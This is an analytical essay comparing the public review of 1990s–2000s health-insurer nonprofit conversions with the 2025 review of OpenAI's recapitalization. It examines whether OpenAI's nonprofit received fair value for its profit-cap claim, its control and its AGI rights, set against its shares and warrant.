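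Legislators may not have thought of a case like this. When California's attorney general proposed the amendments to the hospital regulation, the office typically received fewer than six notices a year, and charities that own AI companies are even rarer. A special statute for them would have seemed odd before OpenAI, but a general law could cover them. For example, Consumer Reports' *A Model Nonprofit Conversion Act* (2020) would require approval for conversions worth $5 million or more.

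The duty to publish valuation documents would fit OpenAI better than any other hospital rule, and the requirement to hold a meeting in the facility's county would fit it worst.

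## What hearings and appraisals did in earlier health conversions

States have reviewed health conversions since the 1980s, some almost entirely in private and some with weeks of public testimony, so there is evidence about what hearings and appraisals achieve. OpenAI's critics mostly cite two California insurers of the 1990s, Health Net and Blue Cross of California, whose conversions paid for large foundations. Maryland and Washington state later reviewed the proposed conversions of the insurers CareFirst and Premera much more publicly, and rejected both.

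| Company | First offer | Who decided | What was public | Who valued the assets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Net, 1991–92 | $104 million | California Department of Corporations | Company's estimate and rival bids | The company, an investment bank and rival bidders | $300 million in cash and 80% of the shares to a foundation |
| Blue Cross of California, 1992–96 | $100 million over 20 years | California Department of Corporations | Main offers and demands, through the press | The stock market and the department's consultants | More than $3.2 billion to two foundations |
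| CareFirst, 2002–03 | $1.3 billion | Maryland's insurance commissioner | Application, hearings, testimony and expert reports | An investment bank working for the state | Refused |
| Premera, 2002–04 | All its initial shares, worth perhaps $500–700 million | Washington's insurance commissioner | Application, hearings, testimony and expert reports | The state's consultants | Refused |

All four companies needed a regulator's approval. Bonta and Jennings had no such veto over OpenAI and would have had to go to court.

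### Health Net and its rival bidders

Health Net was a health maintenance organization (HMO), an insurer that provides care through its own network of doctors and hospitals. It had nearly 900,000 members and valued itself at $104 million when it announced in 1991 that it wanted to become a for-profit company. Judith Bell described the conversion in The American Prospect in 1996. She had been involved herself, as co-director of the west coast office of Consumers Union. That group, which published Consumer Reports, had demanded more scrutiny of the deal. Bell now works for the San Francisco Foundation and belongs to the coalition that petitioned Bonta about OpenAI.

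According to Bell, the Department of Corporations, which regulated HMOs in California, rejected Health Net's valuation. Competitors including Humana and Blue Cross of California then began bidding for the company. Health Net turned them all down but had to give a new foundation $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the shares.

The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) gave different figures in its report on CareFirst. It found that Health Net's board had accepted $127 million from a group of insiders that included the board's chairman, although outsiders had offered up to $300 million and the investment bank Salomon Brothers had valued the company at $250 million to $300 million. The two accounts may describe different stages of the deal. The highest outside bid, the top of the bank's range and the cash the foundation finally received were all $300 million, so it is impossible to tell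 whether the appraisal or the bidding did more to raise the price.

The shares mattered more than the cash. Thirty-three executives bought the other 20 percent of the company for $1.5 million, a price that valued the foundation's 80 percent at only $6 million. By April 1996 the executives' shares were worth about $315 million, and the foundation's assets had reached $800 million to $900 million. The larger cash payment accounts for roughly a quarter of the foundation's gain over the company's first figure of $104 million. Most of the rest presumably came from the rising share price.

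A charity that keeps shares loses less if the appraiser sets the value too low. This is a point in favor of OpenAI's deal, which gave the nonprofit shares and a warrant, but the protection is only proportional to the number of shares a charity gets.

### How Blue Cross of California came to pay $3.2 billion

Blue Cross of California's first plan looked a lot like OpenAI's final one. In 1992 the nonprofit insurer proposed to move most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint Health Networks, sell some of the shares to the public and keep the rest. Blue Cross called this a "restructuring" and argued that it wasn't a conversion, because the nonprofit would survive and own most of WellPoint. OpenAI also told Bonta that its restructuring was not a conversion.

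The Department of Corporations led the review. It persuaded Blue Cross not to give its managers stock options, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), and approved the plan that December without requiring any transfer of charitable assets. In January 1993 WellPoint sold 19.6 percent of its shares to the public for $517 million.

Blue Cross first offered money for charity in a negotiation with a legislator. Assemblyman Phillip Isenberg had sponsored a bill to make the company pay, and in August 1993 it stopped the bill by agreeing to make donations, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. It promised $100 million over 20 years. At an interest rate of 7 percent, payments of $5 million a year for 20 years have a present value of about $53 million.

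That same month Gary Mendoza, the new corporations commissioner, reopened the matter and asked Blue Cross how it would meet its charitable obligations. Talks began in February 1994. In late April his department asked for at least 40 percent of the company's WellPoint shares and $100 million in donations that year. In response, Blue Cross offered 12 million shares and an extra $25 million (*Blue Cross Offers Part of WellPoint*, Los Angeles Times, 1994). In September it agreed to commit all of the nonprofit's assets to a foundation.

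The next table values these steps, using the share price of $30.25 on 12 May 1994 for the three middle rows.

| Date | Offer, demand or transfer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| August 1993 | Donations over 20 years | $100 million |
| April 1994 | The department's demand | About $1.1 billion |
| May 1994 | Blue Cross's reply, including the earlier $100 million | $488 million |
| September 1994 | All the nonprofit's assets | At least $2.4 billion |
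| 1996 | Final transfer to two foundations | More than $3.2 billion |

The total rose by about $3.1 billion. Roughly $2.3 billion of that, or three quarters, came from replacing a fixed donation with the nonprofit's entire stake. The remaining $0.8 billion came from later increases in the share price and from other assets, such as the Blue Cross name and about 310,000 members, which WellPoint acquired under terms reported in the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996). If the stake is valued at the price of the 1993 share sale instead, replacing the donation accounts for closer to two thirds of the increase.

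An appraisal did little to bring this about. The department hired valuation consultants, according to Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* (2013), but the stake's value could be calculated by multiplying 80 million shares by the published price of $30.25. There seems to have been no rival bid for the stake either. The dispute was over how much of it belonged to charity, and Mendoza won mainly by refusing to accept less than the whole stake. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* also credits him. His position was strong because California law required a converting nonprofit to give the value of the company to charity over time. By March 1995 Blue Cross and WellPoint also needed his approval for proposed mergers, as the Los Angeles Times' *Merger Talks Point Up Role of Bureaucrat* (1995) noted, although Blue Cross had already conceded its whole stake by then.

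Public hearings probably added very little to the sum. Bell describes letters of protest, petitions and legal analyses, but no hearing on Blue Cross. California's regulators started holding hearings on such deals around this time. In 2004, the state was about to approve another insurer's takeover of WellPoint without a hearing, which the Los Angeles Times' *No Hearing on HMO Acquisition* called a break with "nearly a decade of practice." If Mendoza held a hearing on Blue Cross in 1995 or 1996, it came after the main concession.

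Outside pressure is harder to dismiss. In April 1994 Mendoza demanded about a third of what the foundations eventually received. The public learned of his demand within weeks, and Harry Snyder, Bell's co-director at Consumers Union, said the steps Mendoza was taking were "not nearly enough." Four months later Blue Cross offered everything. It isn't clear that Snyder and his allies changed Mendoza's mind, but they could at least tell him he was asking for too little. Nobody could tell Bonta or Jennings the same, because neither published what they wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to receive.

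The campaigners had a clearer effect on who would control the money. In September 1994, Blue Cross proposed putting its old board in charge of a foundation that could spend money on election campaigns. Consumer groups objected, and the state's medical association and several unions joined them. In the final deal, most of the money went to a foundation with a mostly new board, now the California Endowment. Former Blue Cross directors kept a majority on the board of a smaller foundation, now the California HealthCare Foundation, but that foundation could not take part in politics.

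Blue Cross of California is mostly an example of a regulator negotiating successfully under public pressure, while newspapers carried both sides' positions. The legislature passed California's hospital statute in 1996, as the deal was closing, so the case doesn't show how that law works in practice. The critics' coalition, in its letter to Bonta posted by the San Francisco Foundation, credited pressure from both the attorney general's office and the Department of Corporations. In Bell's account, the attorney general's main job was to oversee the foundations afterwards.

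### CareFirst and the $68 million in bonuses

CareFirst ran the nonprofit Blue Cross plans of Maryland, Delaware and the Washington, D.C., area. In November 2001 it agreed to become a for-profit company and sell itself for $1.3 billion to WellPoint, the company that Blue Cross of California had created. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, received the application in January 2002 and rejected it in March 2003.

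Larsen's agency, the Maryland Insurance Administration, held seven public comment sessions around the state and 15 days of hearings with witnesses. It collected more than 85,000 pages of documents and ten expert reports, and put the application, transcripts and reports on its website. When CareFirst asked to keep parts of its board minutes secret, officials reviewed the proposed deletions page by page and rejected most of them, often because public companies routinely disclose the same kind of information.

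In March 2002, the month the witnesses began to testify, the public learned that CareFirst's executives would receive $68 million if the sale went through. Maryland's legislature responded by banning such payments and requiring WellPoint to pay entirely in cash. WellPoint acknowledged that it would have been willing to pay the $68 million for the company itself. In January 2003 the two companies withdrew the original bonuses and raised the price by $70 million. The sums are so close that the money very likely moved from the executives to the charitable side of the deal. If so, public disclosure raised the price by about 5 percent. The executives were still to get new retention bonuses, which Larsen found also broke the law.

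Larsen's agency chose the investment firm Blackstone to do the independent appraisal, and WellPoint had to pay for it. In August 2002 Blackstone's four methods gave values from $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion. By February 2003 the shares of similar insurers had fallen, and Blackstone settled on $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion. WellPoint's improved price of $1.37 billion was therefore $80 million to $280 million below Blackstone's valuation. Public hearings also test an appraisal in a way that confidential review does not. At these hearings, WellPoint's bankers criticized parts of Blackstone's method, then admitted that they had used the same method to advise WellPoint's board.

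Larsen treated Blackstone's range as a minimum because he thought a proper auction might have brought in more. An executive of Trigon, a Virginia insurer that had also bid for CareFirst, testified that his company had been ready to make an opening bid of $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion. He said a CareFirst executive then told Trigon it could offer less if it gave CareFirst's directors more seats on its board. CareFirst's executives denied trading seats for money.

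Larsen's agency learned the Trigon story by questioning witnesses under oath in private, and published the transcripts later. An attorney general can also question people under oath in a private investigation, so the testimony supports the case for thorough investigation more than the case for public hearings. Publishing it did, however, let Marylanders judge it for themselves.

The CareFirst case also gives some support to the arguments for confidentiality. William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, testified that he did not try to raise the price after the first bids, because regulators would probably do so later. This resembles the danger in holding a late hearing on OpenAI, that the parties would save concessions for a second round. But Jews was negotiating for the charity, and he might have been just as passive if he had expected a private review.

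WellPoint also refused to hand over its pricing and underwriting data, even though Larsen's agency promised to keep it confidential. Perhaps a company is more guarded when the rest of the proceeding is public. But the refusal hurt WellPoint, because it and CareFirst had the burden of proving that the deal complied with the law, and Larsen inferred that the missing data would have counted against them.

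### Premera and the shares with strings attached

Premera, the Blue Cross insurer for Washington and Alaska, is the closest of the four to OpenAI in that it proposed to pay charity entirely in shares. In September 2002 it asked to become a for-profit company and offered all of its initial stock to two foundations, which would eventually sell the shares and spend the proceeds on public health. Premera estimated the proceeds at $500 million to $700 million.

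Premera offered the foundations 100 percent of the shares, but with restrictions. The foundations would have to sell the shares on a set schedule and would not be free to use them to control the company. In October 2003 the state's consultants reported that such restrictions lowered the shares' value. Premera said only after that report that it had never intended to hand over full market value, according to findings quoted in the Washington Court of Appeals' *Premera v. Kreidler*. It compared its offer to giving away a mortgaged property.

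Mike Kreidler, Washington's elected insurance commissioner, refused Premera's conversion on 15 July 2004 in a 58-page order with findings of fact. He pointed out that the same board and managers controlled the terms on both sides of the transfer, so he had to check that those terms were fair. Washington's conversion statute, like California's, required fair market value only for hospitals. Kreidler applied that standard to Premera anyway, relying on the company's articles of incorporation, its earlier promises and more general laws. The Washington Court of Appeals upheld him, which shows that a regulator can insist on full value even where the hospital rules don't apply. Unlike Bonta and Jennings, however, Kreidler had the power to refuse a conversion, and the insurance laws required a public hearing before he could use it.

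Washington gave outsiders a larger part than Maryland did. Kreidler let four groups join the case as parties: consumers, hospitals, doctors and other providers, and Alaskans. Each group had a lead lawyer. Consumer Reports' *Not in the Public Interest* (2013) describes public hearings in four places, followed by an 11-day proceeding much like a trial, with 41 witnesses and 290 exhibits. The law did not require a study of how a conversion would affect health care, but the consumer groups helped commission one from the University of Washington. Consumers Union praised the process, but it was on the winning side, having helped pay for the study and testified in the case.

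The hearings' effect on the result is less clear. Kreidler's deputy had privately warned Premera in October 2003 that he could not endorse the plan. The state's experts advised against it twice, and the commissioner's staff recommended rejecting it in May 2004. By July the decision seemed "all but inevitable," according to The Seattle Times' *State rejects Premera Blue Cross' for-profit plan* (2004). The state also received nearly 5,400 signed postcards from opponents, which showed Kreidler, who was running for a second term, how people felt. The postcards did not address the value of the restricted shares, a problem the experts had found by reading the contracts.

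The hearings did give Premera a fair chance to prove the experts wrong, and they gave Kreidler a record that survived an appeal.

Alaska's insurance director, Linda Hall, held her own five-day hearing in June 2004, according to the Alaska Division of Insurance's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*. Hall rejected the plan ten days after Kreidler did, but she listed changes that would let Premera try again, including some economic benefit for Alaskan customers and much less control over the Alaska foundation.

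### Ordinary hospital sales in California

Most reviews under California's hospital law are much less dramatic. *Surviving the AG Conversion Process*, a guide for hospital managers by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the usual process before the legislature lengthened the deadlines in 2017. It advises sellers to allow at least 105 days for a decision, one to two weeks for lawyers to redact sensitive material, and up to about $100,000 for the attorney general's consultant to report on health effects. The attorney general has to approve the redactions and "does not always agree."

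The guide also describes the conditions managers can expect, because the attorney general posts his recent decisions online. Buyers usually have to keep essential services open and provide a minimum amount of charity care. Published decisions therefore help the next seller prepare, as critics of the OpenAI review say they should. The guide also recommends talking to the attorney general's office early and often, so private discussions continue alongside the public procedure.

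### What public review cost, and what it missed

By December 1996, conversions had created 81 foundations with $9.3 billion, according to a talk by Isenberg, the former assemblyman, summarized in *Structuring Health Insurance Markets*. The two Blue Cross of California foundations presumably account for about a third of that money. Isenberg also cited a 1998 study in which 12 of 14 state conversion laws required a public hearing. These figures don't compare deals with and without hearings, so they can't show whether hearings increased the amounts foundations received.

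Official valuations were sometimes badly wrong. Bell reports that the HMO PacifiCare was valued at $360,000 when it converted in 1984, and that less than a year later its market value was $45 million. California approved a price of $38 million for another HMO, Family Health Plan, which was worth $135 million two years later. New investment and a rising market might explain much of Family Health Plan's increase, but they are unlikely to explain PacifiCare's 125-fold rise. Some regulators had counted only tangible property and left out contracts, customers and the company's name. Such omissions are a reason to let outsiders read appraisals.

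States sometimes recovered money after approving a deal. Regulators in Georgia, Kentucky and Ohio approved Blue Cross deals without considering the charitable assets. Lawsuits and investigations later produced settlements of between $28 million and $80 million, according to Consumer Reports. The Kentucky settlement took six years. The money came from litigation and negotiation, and there is no sign that hearings played a part.

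Public review was expensive for Premera. The company spent $35 million on its attempt to convert, including about $20 million to reimburse the state for consultants and other costs, according to The Seattle Times. That was 65 percent of its net income for the previous year. For OpenAI, the same expense would have been trivial compared with a $130 billion stake.

Delay is a more serious drawback, but private talks can also be slow. Larsen's review of CareFirst took almost 14 months, only slightly longer than Jennings's review of OpenAI. Kreidler's took 22 months. The Blue Cross of California case, which involved the most negotiation, lasted nearly three years from Mendoza's first request to the final deal.

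The largest cost of rejecting the conversions may be the money that never reached a foundation. Maryland gave up an offer of $1.37 billion, which it would have shared with Delaware and Washington, D.C., and Premera's foundations got nothing. Both commissioners worried that a for-profit insurer would make coverage more expensive or harder to get. Hall and Conover's study of Blue Cross conversions, summarized by the Milbank Memorial Fund, found little evidence of unusual price increases. Doctors and hospitals suffered most, because the converted insurers demanded deep discounts. The researchers warned that their evidence was imperfect, but if they were right, Maryland and Washington may have turned down large endowments partly to avoid a harm that would not have happened. But both commissioners had another good reason to refuse, because they also found the payment inadequate.

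Public officials can also have their own plans for a converting charity's assets. When Empire Blue Cross converted in New York, the state government took the assets and used them to subsidize health care institutions and repay political obligations, according to *The curious conversion of Empire Blue Cross*. OpenAI's promise to Bonta to stay in California also benefits the state but not the charity's beneficiaries elsewhere, though it is a far milder case.

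### How far the cases apply to OpenAI

Officials had the power to refuse in all four cases, so it is hard to credit hearings or appraisals alone for the outcomes. Mendoza could hold out for the whole stake because Blue Cross needed his approval. Bonta had some leverage over OpenAI because it wanted his promise not to object, but he had less than Mendoza had over Blue Cross.

As a remedy, California made Blue Cross give its shares to separate foundations, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit kept its shares and its control of the business. In that respect, OpenAI's structure resembles Blue Cross's in early 1993, before Mendoza reopened the deal. The coalition wanted Bonta to move the assets to independent charities, as California had done with Blue Cross.

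A health foundation can pursue its purpose by paying for clinics, but OpenAI's mission concerns how the company itself develops AGI, and a foundation that only made grants would have little say in that. Giving up control would therefore have hindered OpenAI's nonprofit in its mission more than it hindered Blue Cross. Bonta could have asked for a compromise in which an independent charity received the 26 percent stake while the nonprofit kept the Class N shares that give it control of the PBC's board.

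Blackstone's appraisal of CareFirst is an encouraging precedent for publishing appraisals. But Blackstone could compare CareFirst with listed insurers and with earlier sales of similar companies, so its job was easier than that of Jennings's adviser, Moelis.

Premera's case applies more directly to OpenAI, because a reviewer can check the terms attached to shares without predicting the future of AI. The state's experts could tell from the contracts alone that 100 percent of Premera's stock was worth less than 100 percent of the company. Outsiders can't check everything OpenAI's nonprofit received in this way, because the full terms of its warrant are not public.

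## Whether the nonprofit received fair value, and who could check

In October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice announced that Attorney General Jennings had retained the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser on OpenAI's recapitalization, "to fully analyze the proposed transaction." But Aguilar and Bracy, two leaders of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, wrote in July 2026 that "no independent appraiser confirmed the Foundation received fair value" for the charitable assets it gave up.

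Both statements can be true, because a bank can analyze a deal without appraising the assets, or appraise them without concluding that the price is fair. Jennings has not published Moelis's conclusion, so Aguilar and Bracy could not have learned it from her announcement. Their claim would have been better supported if they had written that no independent appraiser had publicly confirmed the price.

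### Moelis's work for Delaware

The most specific account of the bank's job dates from May 2025, before Jennings named the bank. The Wall Street Journal reported that she was hiring one to independently value the shares the nonprofit would hold in the new company, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI's $300 Billion Public-Benefit Shift Faces Scrutiny*. Zeff (2025), in *Delaware attorney general reportedly hires a bank to evaluate OpenAI’s restructuring plan*, noted that OpenAI and Microsoft already had banks.

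Moelis therefore very likely valued the nonprofit's new shares, and it worked for a client with no stake in OpenAI. Valuing the shares was the easier part of the job because investors had recently priced the company. Whether the exchange was fair also depends on the value of what the nonprofit gave up, and Jennings's office has not said whether Moelis estimated that value.

Her office also hasn't said whether Moelis wrote a fairness opinion, a full appraisal or neither. Moelis's analysts supported Delaware's lawyers in the talks with OpenAI, and a bank can help in that role without issuing a formal opinion. The Statement of No Objection probably doesn't contain a valuation, since Not For Private Gain reviewed it in detail and still could not judge the price.

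California may have had a financial adviser too. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a summary on the podcast's website, says both attorneys general hired independent financial advisers "to confirm this was a fair deal." The summary accompanies an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan. It gives the advisers' purpose but doesn't name any firm or report what they concluded. The unnamed "advisors" in Bonta's MOU could equally have been lawyers.

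The California Attorney General's MOU uses the language of fairness opinions, so OpenAI may have given Bonta such an opinion from its own bank. If it did, he was relying at least partly on an expert the company had chosen, a risk Public Citizen had warned about.

Aguilar and Bracy argue that OpenAI's investors should worry too, because without independent confirmation that the price was fair, a court or another regulator could later make the company give the nonprofit more shares. A court would probably hesitate to reopen a deal that two attorneys general had reviewed. Still, if Moelis did conclude that the price was fair, publishing that conclusion would benefit OpenAI and its shareholders as much as the critics.

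### What the nonprofit gave up

The largest item was the nonprofit's claim on all profits above the investors' caps. The nonprofit also had a small claim on profits below the caps. According to the coalition's April 2025 petition, posted by the San Francisco Foundation, the nonprofit would receive no profits for years and then at most 2 percent for the foreseeable future. Microsoft alone could take up to 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its investment. Not For Private Gain also puts the nonprofit's old stake at about 2 percent, based on press reports from 2023.

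The nonprofit also gave up some control. It no longer manages the business directly. It alone appoints the PBC's directors, but according to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes against removal, roughly nine tenths of the remaining votes would be needed, so this is a fairly small loss of control, smaller than giving up day-to-day management.

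Public Citizen had used a control premium of 20 to 30 percent. At a company value of $500 billion, that premium would be $100 billion to $150 billion. But the nonprofit kept much of its control. If full control was worth $100 billion and the nonprofit lost a quarter of it, fair compensation would be $25 billion. Estimating the share it lost is a matter of judgment, and two honest appraisers could easily differ by tens of billions of dollars.

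The nonprofit's rights over AGI are even harder to price. OpenAI had once promised that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." Microsoft's license excluded them, and Microsoft would have lost access if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the new terms, an independent panel must verify such a declaration. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel does so or until 2030, whichever comes first, Fortune (2025) reported. The nonprofit can still block a release on safety grounds, but it has no separate right to govern AGI.

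A bank could estimate what Microsoft would pay for a longer license, but it would struggle to value the nonprofit's freedom to decide that AGI should not be sold at all. Using that freedom would cost money, so an appraiser using ordinary financial methods would assign it no value, although it may have mattered more to the mission than any number of shares. A finding that the exchange was financially fair would therefore not settle whether the nonprofit should have agreed to it.

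### What it received

The nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth $130 billion, based on a value of $500 billion for the whole company. If the nonprofit already owned 2 percent, worth $10 billion, it received another 24 percentage points, worth $120 billion, in return for everything it gave up.

The nonprofit also received a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises tenfold. OpenAI describes this rise as coming "after 15 years," but Not For Private Gain reads that as any time within 15 years. If the price passed the mark in year 9 and fell back below it by year 15, the warrant would trigger only on the second reading. The target is demanding on either reading, because a tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year, and a ninefold rise would bring the nonprofit no extra shares.

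Obsolete, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the warrant could give the nonprofit shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company's value reached $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain was concerned that because the warrant rewards the nonprofit for fast growth, it might influence the nonprofit's safety committee when it decides whether to hold back a model.

Finally, the MOU requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, for free, the research, AI models and staff time it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This help could be worth a lot to a charity that wants to study AI safety. But an appraiser could count it toward fair value only if it were new, and the nonprofit presumably had at least as much access when it managed the business itself.

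### Other figures for the nonprofit's assets

In February 2025, Musk's group bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. The bid came from a competitor, so it is weak evidence of what a neutral buyer would have paid. It is also a poor benchmark for October. The bid was 62 percent of the $157 billion valuation from OpenAI's last completed funding round, and 29 percent of the $340 billion valuation at which it was reportedly raising money. The nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth more than the bid eight months later mainly because the company's value had risen so much. However, Musk's group was also bidding for the nonprofit's control, most of which the nonprofit kept in October.

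The coalition's figure is higher. A May 2026 press release, Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), puts the nonprofit's assets at a minimum of $180 billion but gives no calculation. A 26 percent stake would be worth that much if the whole company were worth about $692 billion, so the coalition may have multiplied the nonprofit's new stake by a more recent valuation of OpenAI. In that case, the $180 billion measures what the nonprofit has now and doesn't show that it gave up more than it received. The $300 billion in Benzinga's headline was the value of the entire company in spring 2025.

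One critic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, estimated in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had lost more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion. He started from an estimate by Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, that the old caps limited investors to about $272 billion in total. If investors could never receive more than that, the nonprofit owned the rest.

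This argument is stronger than it may look because it doesn't require a forecast. If OpenAI was worth $500 billion and everyone else could get at most $272 billion, the nonprofit's claim was worth at least $228 billion, or $98 billion more than its new shares. At $1 trillion, the value OpenAI reportedly hoped for in an initial public offering, the claim would be worth at least $468 billion more than the shares.

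However, the result depends on two figures that outsiders don't have. One is the company's value with the caps in place. Investors may have accepted a $500 billion valuation only because they expected OpenAI to remove the caps, as Public Citizen argued. If the company would have been worth $400 billion with the caps, the same subtraction gives $128 billion, almost exactly what the nonprofit received.

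The other is the total of the caps, which must have grown as OpenAI raised more money. Mowshowitz warned that an estimate had to allow for later funding. A hypothetical tenfold cap on the $40 billion round of 2025 would have let investors take another $400 billion, raising the total to $672 billion, and the subtraction would then prove nothing. But if the total was below $370 billion, 26 percent of a $500 billion company was too little even before any allowance for AGI. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the total, which would not reveal any of its plans.

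### Why the profit caps are so hard to price

If the caps were higher than the company's present value, the nonprofit's claim would pay only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well. An appraiser would then need to know how likely that was, and couldn't work it out from the company's share price.

The figures in this example are invented, and all sums are present values. Suppose that investors' caps total $1 trillion, that the nonprofit gets everything above them, and that OpenAI pays its owners either $10 trillion in total or a much smaller amount. In the $10 trillion case, the warrant would give the nonprofit another 10 percent of the company.

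| Chance of $10 trillion | Payout otherwise | Value of company today | Value of old claim | 26% of shares | Warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500 billion | $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion | $0 |
| 1% | $404 billion | $500 billion | $90 billion | $130 billion | $10 billion |
| 2% | $306 billion | $500 billion | $180 billion | $130 billion | $20 billion |
| 4% | $104 billion | $500 billion | $360 billion | $130 billion | $40 billion |

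If the chance of success is 1 percent, the nonprofit's old claim on the $9 trillion above the caps is worth $90 billion. At 4 percent, it is worth $360 billion. The new shares and warrant are worth more than the old claim only if the chance is below about 1.6 percent, and nobody can measure the chance precisely enough to tell whether it is.

The company is worth $500 billion in every row. Investors who agree on that price can still disagree about what the old claim was worth, because a small chance of a very high value and a good chance of a moderate one can produce the same average. For a large listed company, an appraiser could use the prices of traded options to estimate how likely investors think a big rise is, but OpenAI had no such market.

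Sam Altman gave a reason to think profits were unlikely to reach the caps. In his May 2025 announcement that the caps would go, quoted by Obsolete, he wrote that they had made sense when one company might dominate AGI but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." Competition does make enormous profits less likely for any one company. Obsolete replied that nobody would spend so much political effort on removing caps that investors never expected to reach. That suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI also had another motive for removing the caps, because ordinary shares are much easier to sell to the public.

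OpenAI told Bonta that its structure had put off many investors, which suggests a higher chance of profits above the caps. If the caps deterred them, these investors must have thought large profits fairly likely, and the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps was then valuable. OpenAI could answer that investors disliked the nonprofit's control and didn't much care about the caps. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist who opposed the restructuring, thought that caps of 100 times the money invested hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise funds. His argument undermines OpenAI's reason for the deal, but it also suggests that the claim to profits above those caps was not worth very much to anyone.

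Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and left the caps on the old ones, so its need for new money doesn't explain why it removed the caps for earlier investors. But those investors had bargaining power, because Microsoft could block the restructuring and some recent investors had made their funding conditional on it. The nonprofit may have had to share some of the gains to get their consent, but we can't infer how much from their bargaining power alone.

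Valuations that assume AGI are so large that they don't mean very much. The economist Anton Korinek has estimated that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion to the world. Obsolete used his assumptions to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority of that and Microsoft less than 1 percent. Under the new one, the nonprofit's 26 percent would be worth about $8 trillion. Mowshowitz, who thinks the nonprofit was robbed, calls this calculation "deeply silly." An extra trillion dollars may do little good in a world that rich, and OpenAI once warned investors that nobody could be sure what role money would play after AGI. Still, an appraiser who gave this scenario even a 1 percent chance would add about $300 billion to the value of the nonprofit's old claim.

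### What a published appraisal would need to include

To check an appraisal, an outsider would need the final figure and enough of the inputs to redo the calculation with different assumptions. OpenAI could keep much of the underlying material secret.

| Input | What outsiders would need | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' caps | The total, and whether it rises over time | Each investor's own cap |
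| Profits below the caps | The nonprofit's percentage, and who gets paid before it | The investors' contracts |
| Company value | The date, the method, and an estimate with the caps still in place | Unpublished accounts |
| Very large profits | The old claim's value at several stated probabilities | OpenAI's forecasts and its expected date for AGI |
| Waiting and risk | The discount rate and the reasons for it | Nothing |
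| Control and AGI | Which powers the nonprofit lost, and any value given to them | Security procedures |
| Warrant | The number of shares, the date of the price test, and what happens if OpenAI is sold | Nothing |
| The appraiser | Who paid, and whether the fee depended on the deal closing | Nothing |

Most items in the first column are contract terms, which reveal nothing about how OpenAI builds its models. The main exception is the probability of very large profits, which could be published as a range to limit what it reveals. Knowing what Moelis or OpenAI believed in October 2025 is useful mainly for checking whether the appraiser picked a convenient figure.

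People other than bankers could check the valuation. A graduate student in finance who had the total of the caps and the terms of the warrant could build a better version of the invented table in an afternoon. Someone with access to similar contracts at other companies might notice a term that Moelis had missed, just as Washington's experts noticed the restrictions on Premera's shares. Outsiders would be less useful in valuing control, because they would mostly be replacing one judgment with another.

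### What later valuations add

The New York Times apparently published the first value for the warrant in December 2026, in a report on the nonprofit's tax filing relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion on 31 December 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, which are almost certainly the warrant.

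The warrant was worth about 19 percent as much as the nonprofit's shares. If that proportion held at closing in October 2025, the nonprofit received about $155 billion in total. Estimates that count only the $130 billion in shares would then make the exchange look worse for the nonprofit than it was.

The figure also helps estimate what the old claim was worth. The warrant and the old claim both depended on OpenAI becoming enormously valuable, so whoever valued the warrant had to estimate how likely that was. Under the invented assumptions above, if the warrant were for 10 percent of the company, a value of $26.8 billion would imply about a 2.7 percent chance of the $10 trillion outcome. The old claim would then have been worth $241 billion, far more than the nonprofit got. If the warrant were for 20 percent, the implied chance would be only 1.3 percent and the old claim would have been worth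 $121 billion, making the deal a good one. An outsider who knew the warrant's real terms and the total of the caps could do this calculation properly.

The rise in the nonprofit's shares is much weaker evidence, because its old claim would have risen too. The shares gained about $10 billion in the two months after closing, and at a company value of $1 trillion, the 26 percent stake would be worth $260 billion. But with caps of $272 billion, the old claim would have grown from at least $228 billion at a company value of $500 billion to at least $728 billion at $1 trillion. The nonprofit would have gained on paper but lost more than that gain compared with keeping its old claim.

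A fall in the share price would prove just as little. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its internal projections. If growth stays disappointing, the profits may never reach the old caps, and the nonprofit will be far better off with its shares. But a charity that sells a lottery ticket before the draw for half its value has made a bad sale, even if the ticket loses. Whether the exchange was fair depends on what the parties could reasonably have known in October 2025, and Moelis's analysis from that time would be much better evidence of that than any later share price.

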